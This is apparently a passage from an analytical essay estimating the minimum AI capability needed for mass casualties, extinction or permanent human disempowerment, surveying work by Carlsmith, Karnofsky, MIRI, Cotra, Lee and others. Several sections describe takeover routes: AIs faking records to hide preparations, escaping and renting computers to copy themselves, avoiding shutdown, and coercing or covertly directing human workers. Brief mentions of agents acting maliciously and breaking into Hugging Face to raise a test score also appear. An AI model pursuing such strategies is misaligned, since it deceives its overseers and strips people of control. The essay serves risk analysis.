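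One commenter answered that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of killing everyone, and losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at doing so. The commenter also thought that even a very intelligent AI would have limited tools, so critics should describe a method that would work. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill the others. It added that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

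If each attempt on a guarded target has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of ending the whole effort, an AI that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability p / (p + q). This formula helps settle part of the dispute. Once nobody can stop the AI, q is zero, so even a very small p leads to eventual success. Unlimited time can therefore make up for low ability at killing the last survivors, but not for low ability at seizing control, because people can still stop the AI while it is trying.

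The Observatory's reply lowers the minimum capability needed for extinction only if taking over the world requires less capability than killing everyone directly. This seems plausible, since an AI in control would no longer have to hide and could keep human maintainers until it had replaced them. But an AI taking this route must still be capable of taking control. The reply is therefore a good reason to study disempowerment, but not a reason to think that a weak system could cause extinction.

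### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

An AI that had taken control might still leave people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and humanity would have a 25 per cent chance of going extinct within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

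He attributes the largest part of his estimate, a 15 per cent chance, to industrial growth so extensive that it destroys the conditions people need to live. He thinks a small amount of concern for humans would often prevent this, because keeping them alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. He attributes about 5 percentage points to killing during the takeover and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead.

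An AI with all the power could destroy humanity as a side effect, much as a construction company destroys an anthill. This seems to contradict the RAND team's view that extinction requires intent, but the team probably had in mind an AI that people could still resist, which would have to persist deliberately against their efforts. Intent is therefore less important once an AI is powerful enough.

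Less powerful AIs would be less likely to take over, but Greenblatt also thinks they would probably kill a larger share of people if they did, because it would be harder for them to secure control without doing so.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or almost total extermination. He thinks people would fight back, so a hostile superintelligence would either lose early or kill nearly everyone to remove the threat. He gives only an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone, while few kill around half of those on board.

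The airliner comparison is weak for less capable systems. Everyone on an airliner is in the same crash, but a disaster on one continent may not reach people on another. Levin answers that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill humanity many times over, but that is no reason to expect the same pattern from a system that can barely cause one large disaster.

### The gap between the two floors

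Forecasters have also rated extinction less likely than a very large catastrophe. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports older forecasts of whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this at 12 per cent and the chance of extinction at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent.

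They thus considered extinction four or five times less likely than the smaller catastrophe. But the smaller catastrophe would still kill about 800 million people, tens of thousands of times the highest estimate of Bhopal's death toll. The forecasts also cover only how likely each outcome is, not how capable an AI would have to be to cause it.

Such ratios can also mislead people about safety. If 20 of 100 possible catastrophes would end in extinction, and better defences prevented 5 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80, the number of extinctions would fall by a quarter. But the share of catastrophes that ended in extinction would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging safety only by the chance of recovery after a catastrophe.

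The better evidence for a large gap comes from what each kind of harm requires. At a badly protected plant, a program with almost no skill could cause mass deaths with a single action. No single action at any known plant or arsenal appears able to kill everyone. To do that, an AI would have to keep acting against the survivors or first take control of the world, and either would take far more skill.

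The systems of 2026 also seem unable to take control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios writes that AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But it also notes that agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble what people fear.

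The gap could shrink even if the AI itself became no more skilled. If companies built factories and power stations that needed no human workers, an AI with access to them would have less to build for itself. It would still need a reason to use them against every survivor, or enough power that people's survival no longer affected its plans.

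## What permanent human disempowerment would take

To take away humanity's control over its own future, an AI system would have to do much more than cause one disaster, because people who are still alive can try to win their power back. It would not have to reach the last survivors on remote islands, however.

### Why destruction is not enough

To keep control, an AI would have to withstand governments, armies and any rival AI systems, and prevent people from recovering, possibly for centuries. It would also have to keep its own machines running, because chips fail and power stations need fuel and repairs. An AI that shut down the world's power grids might cut off its own electricity. A program that destroyed a country's government by accident would do nothing to keep control, and the survivors could form a new government.

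Permanence is probably the hardest part. If an AI's control has a chance r of ending in any year, the chance that it lasts for T years is

P(control lasts T years) = (1 − r)^T

If r is 1 per cent, the AI has a 37 per cent chance of still being in control after a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance after a thousand years. An AI that is only fairly good at putting down rebellions is therefore unlikely to keep control permanently. It would have to bring r almost to zero, for example by making sure that people could never again organise, arm themselves or build a rival.

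Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) was an early paper that distinguished the power to cause a catastrophe from the power to rule. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world. Sotala added the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious damage around the world and ten million or more deaths.

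An AI that could dominate the world could presumably also kill ten million people, so a decisive advantage can't be easier to get than a major one, and it may be much harder. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, suggests that domination may require safety from existing and future attacks. Sotala points out that anyone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Starting that war would not give the person control of the world afterwards.

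Sotala also argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if it had a few "crucial capabilities", such as skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. How much skill it needs depends on the world's defences. According to the publisher's summary of Sotala's chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. However, that claim is about catastrophic risk. An AI with one such skill might do enormous damage and still be unable to govern.

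A weak system might attack even when it expects to lose, because a rival AI might take over first if it waited. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build misaligned systems of moderate ability, and several attack early because they expect their chances to get worse. The attacks cause catastrophic damage before people contain them all. Humans would still be in control, but the disorder could make it easier for a later system to succeed.

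### Systems that would work to keep power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, looks for the kind of system that could permanently disempower more or less everyone. He concentrates on systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability**: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
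- **Agentic planning**: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness**: its model is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

The valve controller has none of these. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, does plan in Carlsmith's sense, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

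Planning and awareness matter because they allow a system to resist correction. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't fight people who try to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see how such a system could cause an existential catastrophe before anyone contained it. This is a strong reason to think that a hostile takeover requires much more capability than an industrial disaster, but a weaker one when people are content to leave a harmful system running.

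None of the three properties requires AI that matches people at everything. But Carlsmith deliberately set the conditions low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. In 2021 he thought there was about a 65 per cent chance that systems with all three properties would be feasible by 2070, and about a 5 per cent chance that they would have caused an existential catastrophe by then. That implies a risk of roughly 8 per cent if the systems are feasible. A year later he raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10 per cent.

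The best agents of 2026 seem to meet at least part of this description, since they can plan for days and OpenAI rates one of its models Critical for cybersecurity. Evidence that they seek power is more limited. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of a misaligned goal, and called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". She had interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptical of the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a closer example than any she found, but they were pursuing a test score rather than lasting control over people.

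### A threshold defined by its effects

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start from an AI system's effects on the world rather than its skills. They call a system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and nobody could stop or reverse the change even if every person alive agreed to try.

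A prepotent system would not necessarily kill anyone. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned only if it would make human survival impossible. They think most prepotent systems would do so unless developers took great care, because people need clean air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. But their definition leaves out some forms of disempowerment, since it would not count a system that kept everyone alive but gave them no say in anything.

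They argue that AI could threaten humanity's existence without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. Any of three abilities might be enough:

- **Technological autonomy**: doing science and engineering better than the combined efforts of the world's top experts.
- **Replication speed**: copying itself and consuming resources too fast for civilisation to respond.
- **Social acumen**: manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources.

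Technological autonomy is a very high bar, even if a system that met it could not hold a conversation. Fast replication looks like the best candidate for a low bar. As Critch and Krueger point out, a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to overcome the animal's immune system. But a host's cells contain everything a virus needs to copy itself, while a machine that copied itself would need mines, chip factories and power stations. Software can spread much faster, but only to existing computers, which people could disconnect, though doing so might cause enormous disruption.

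Defining the danger by its effects avoids having to guess which mix of skills would produce it, but it also means a developer can't test a new model for prepotence directly. Critch and Krueger list failing to recognise prepotence in time as one of the ways a disaster could begin. A system could also become prepotent after its release, so a test that was accurate then might be badly out of date a year later.

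### Human-level AI in very large numbers

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

His calculation uses the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations, which is 10,000 times the threshold in the California and New York laws. He assumes that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so

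copies = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year with as much computation as it used in training. That is equal to around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more cheaply, so their number might soon reach billions.

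The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes ten times her central estimate of the computation available by 2036. Using her central figures for both would give only about 3 million copies. But a developer with a tenth of the training computation might not be able to train a human-level system at all. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his, because they put the first human-level system later, when more computation would be available.

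One objection is that people could unplug the computers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They could also fake their records, so that a company believed its AIs were working on its products when they were preparing a takeover. He admits the threat of shutdown would make things harder for the AIs. He thinks a large population of them would probably find a way around it, but his examples show only that this is conceivable.

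Another objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs cooperate against people. That is a large assumption, because while copies of one model might share a harmful goal, models from competing developers could have goals that conflict with each other as much as with ours. Karnofsky sets aside why AIs would turn on people and asks only whether they could win. He also expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

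Keeping the number of AIs small might not remove the danger. If computing power were cheap and few AIs were using it, a single escaped system could rent some, make copies of itself and use their earnings to rent more. The escaped system would have to be good at breaking into computers and finding human helpers, so it would need more skill than one of a large population of AIs that companies had already created.

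Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* also tries to describe a dangerous AI without relying on superintelligent feats. It rules out exotic nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and persuasion beyond the level of the best human con artist. The author thinks the AI needs "the right mix of capabilities", not superiority at everything. The imagined system is still far from weak, since it can think 100 times faster than a person, has an excellent memory and is better than people at strategic planning. The author also observes that it would be severely limited in seventeenth-century London, which had no internet and no computers to rent.

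### Whether AI would stay near human level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees the danger at a much higher level of capability. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that the expected result of building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods is human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively soon.

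MIRI's position does not imply that human-level AI would be safe. MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay at that level for long, so a plan for living with human-level systems would soon be out of date. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Computers also work much faster than brains, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. AI systems might then speed up their own improvement.

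MIRI uses the phrase "minimum floor on capabilities" to mean the least a superintelligence could do, not the least an AI would need to defeat humanity. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and so do about two hundred years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win a war for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

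Fast thinking doesn't speed up everything, however. If a share f of a project's time goes on thinking and the AI thinks s times as fast as a person, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human will finish a project only about twice as fast if thinking takes up half the time, and about 99 times as fast if thinking takes up 99 per cent. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow a superintelligence down, but expects it to replace some tests with careful planning, as designers of space probes do because each launch is expensive. This is plausible for some technologies, but nobody knows for how many.

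The example of Go also has limits. A Go program can play millions of practice games and always knows who won, but an AI can't practise overthrowing a government that way. MIRI itself expects weaker AIs to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. If that unevenness lasted ten years, people would be living with systems that might be excellent hackers but poor factory managers, and it would matter in practice whether such systems could take control.

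Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* treats escape and takeover as separate problems. Even if a reckless company let its AI escape easily, the AI would still have to outcompete humanity, and Redwood thinks this would certainly require a very capable system. It gives rough guesses of the risk if a developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment:

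| What the AI can do | Risk, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Make AI research 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Only just automate AI research completely | 25% |

Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain. It guesses that the risk rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but no row marks a point below which takeover is impossible. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If the two measures are roughly comparable, this suggests that Anthropic had not yet reached the first row.

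### Machines that could do without people

An AI that wanted to rule forever would need working hardware, however intelligent it was. In January 2026 Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She means a population of AI systems that, with its supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

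Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain the power supply and repair or replace their own hardware. They could make some extra copies of themselves by improving their software, but would eventually need more chips. To make chips, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers with extremely precise machines. They would also have to build data centres and power stations to run the new chips. As they used up materials, they would need to find substitutes. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would require them to discover new science.

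Self-sufficiency depends on access as well as capability. An AI with the skill to build and repair power plants is not yet self-sufficient if people still do that work because it lacks the robots. Cotra expects this gap to close quickly. AI companies are already trying to automate their own work, so she doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in their industry by more than a couple of years once the technology is good enough.

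AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon stop working themselves, so a system that planned ahead would avoid this. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

### The dispute over robots

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks the chance of one existing within twenty years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that one will never exist. They discuss the reasons for their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026).

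Much of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are limited by their intelligence or by their bodies. Cotra suspects the main problem is a lack of intelligence, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, whereas robots that can dance still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Cotra acknowledges that roboticists haven't settled this, and would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million.

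The number of robots matters too. Cotra notes that manufacturers already make around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year and no robots broke, there would be 5 million after about nine years and 100 million after about thirteen. Cotra talks of an AI civilisation needing millions of bodies, a number this growth would reach within her ten years. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion, and expects that to take ten to twenty years from a working prototype, which nobody has built yet.

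Robots do break, and Lee considers repair a serious obstacle. The number of repairs or replacements needed each year is

repairs per year = working robots / average working life in years

Keeping 5 million robots running would take 500,000 repairs a year if each robot failed once every ten years, but 260 million if each failed once a week. A human body, by contrast, can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

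Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but Lee expects the company to need years to replace most taxi drivers. These examples show how slowly machines can spread even when they work, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if much more capable AI were designing the machines and running the factories, as Cotra expects.

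Cotra also thinks AIs might not need humanoid robots. A superintelligent system could direct laboratory research on tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological ones. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that it might work eventually but thinks it could take decades. If Cotra is right, AIs could become self-sufficient sooner, but only with a system far more capable than any in 2026.

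### What the textbooks leave out

Even with perfect robots, an AI would need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that by then AIs may be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how profitable it would be to replace the workers, since factories have probably automated most of the routine tasks already. Cotra replies that AI companies need far more chips than manufacturers can make, so anything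 that makes it easier to build new factories will be worth a lot.

Cotra's first answer is more convincing for chip factories than for the rest of the economy. AI also depends on mines, transport and thousands of components, and few companies have a strong reason to automate every job involved. She expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining jobs, so her forecast depends on robots that can learn unfamiliar work as well as on automating the most valuable jobs.

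### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of human workers to sustain them. Automation could reduce this number long before it eliminated the need for human workers. She asks whether an AI population might get by with a thousand people doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces.

Lee thinks it would take far more than that, probably tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread over the world. If a factory needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, since this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If sustaining the AIs took as much work as 100 million people can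 do, automating 99 per cent of it would still leave work for a million.

Lee and Cotra would watch for different signs of progress. Lee would take rapid growth in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots as evidence that he is wrong, even if the robots' hands were poor. Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it needs each year. If automation doesn't take over more of that work in the next few years, she will expect self-sufficiency to come later.

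### Ruling through workers

An AI might take control while it still needs human workers, if it could command enough of them. Lee thinks a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people follow its instructions could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace the people. He hopes people would refuse to live like that.

Refusal is a much stronger defence when the AI needs many workers. Suppose one worker in a thousand sabotages the machines each year. An AI with 1,000 workers would face about one saboteur a year, and an AI with 10 million would face 10,000. A small workforce is also easier to watch, threaten or pay. Cotra therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether AIs need a million people or a thousand, since if they need only a thousand, a few thousand coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep them going.

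The workers might not know that they are working for an AI. Sotala describes a system that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The staff would keep doing their jobs for their usual pay, so the AI would not need threats or robots. In another of his scenarios, people hand over one function after another to narrow AI systems, and upgrades make some of these systems generally intelligent while people are still unwilling to give them up.

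Fairly weak systems could contribute more to this route than to any other, because no single system has to defeat anyone. But while the systems are still weak, people can replace them or ignore their advice if they are willing to accept the disadvantages. Sotala's scenario ends with general intelligence, so it doesn't show that narrow systems could make disempowerment permanent by themselves.

Permanent control is also harder for an AI that depends on human workers. Each new generation of workers could rebel, so the yearly chance of losing control, r, would probably stay above zero. To rule permanently, the AI would have to keep its workers obedient forever or become self-sufficient while it still controls them. So an AI could need less capability to seize power than to keep it.

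The proposals set different minimums partly because they describe different endpoints.

| Proposal | Endpoint | Abilities required | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala: major strategic advantage | Ten million or more deaths | One or more crucial capabilities, such as cyberwarfare, or authority over existing weapons | The world's defences are weak where the AI is strong |
| Sotala: decisive strategic advantage | Complete world domination | Enough crucial capabilities to overcome every opponent | A few skills are enough to keep power as well as seize it |
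| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | Advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | Systems that only just meet these conditions are strong enough to succeed |
| Critch and Krueger | A transformation of the Earth that nobody can stop | Technological autonomy, fast replication or social acumen | One of these abilities is enough without the others |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Everyone killed, enslaved or contained | Human-level skills in hundreds of millions of copies | The AIs cooperate and find somewhere safe from shutdown |
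| MIRI | Human extinction | Superiority to people in all areas | AI passes human level quickly, and slow physical work doesn't hold it back |
| Cotra: self-sufficient AI | AIs that can survive and grow without people | Running and expanding the whole industrial system behind AI | Robots and practical knowledge are ready within about ten years |
| Cotra and Lee: AI with human workers | Control that still depends on people | Directing a workforce and keeping it obedient | The AI needs few enough workers, and they don't rebel |
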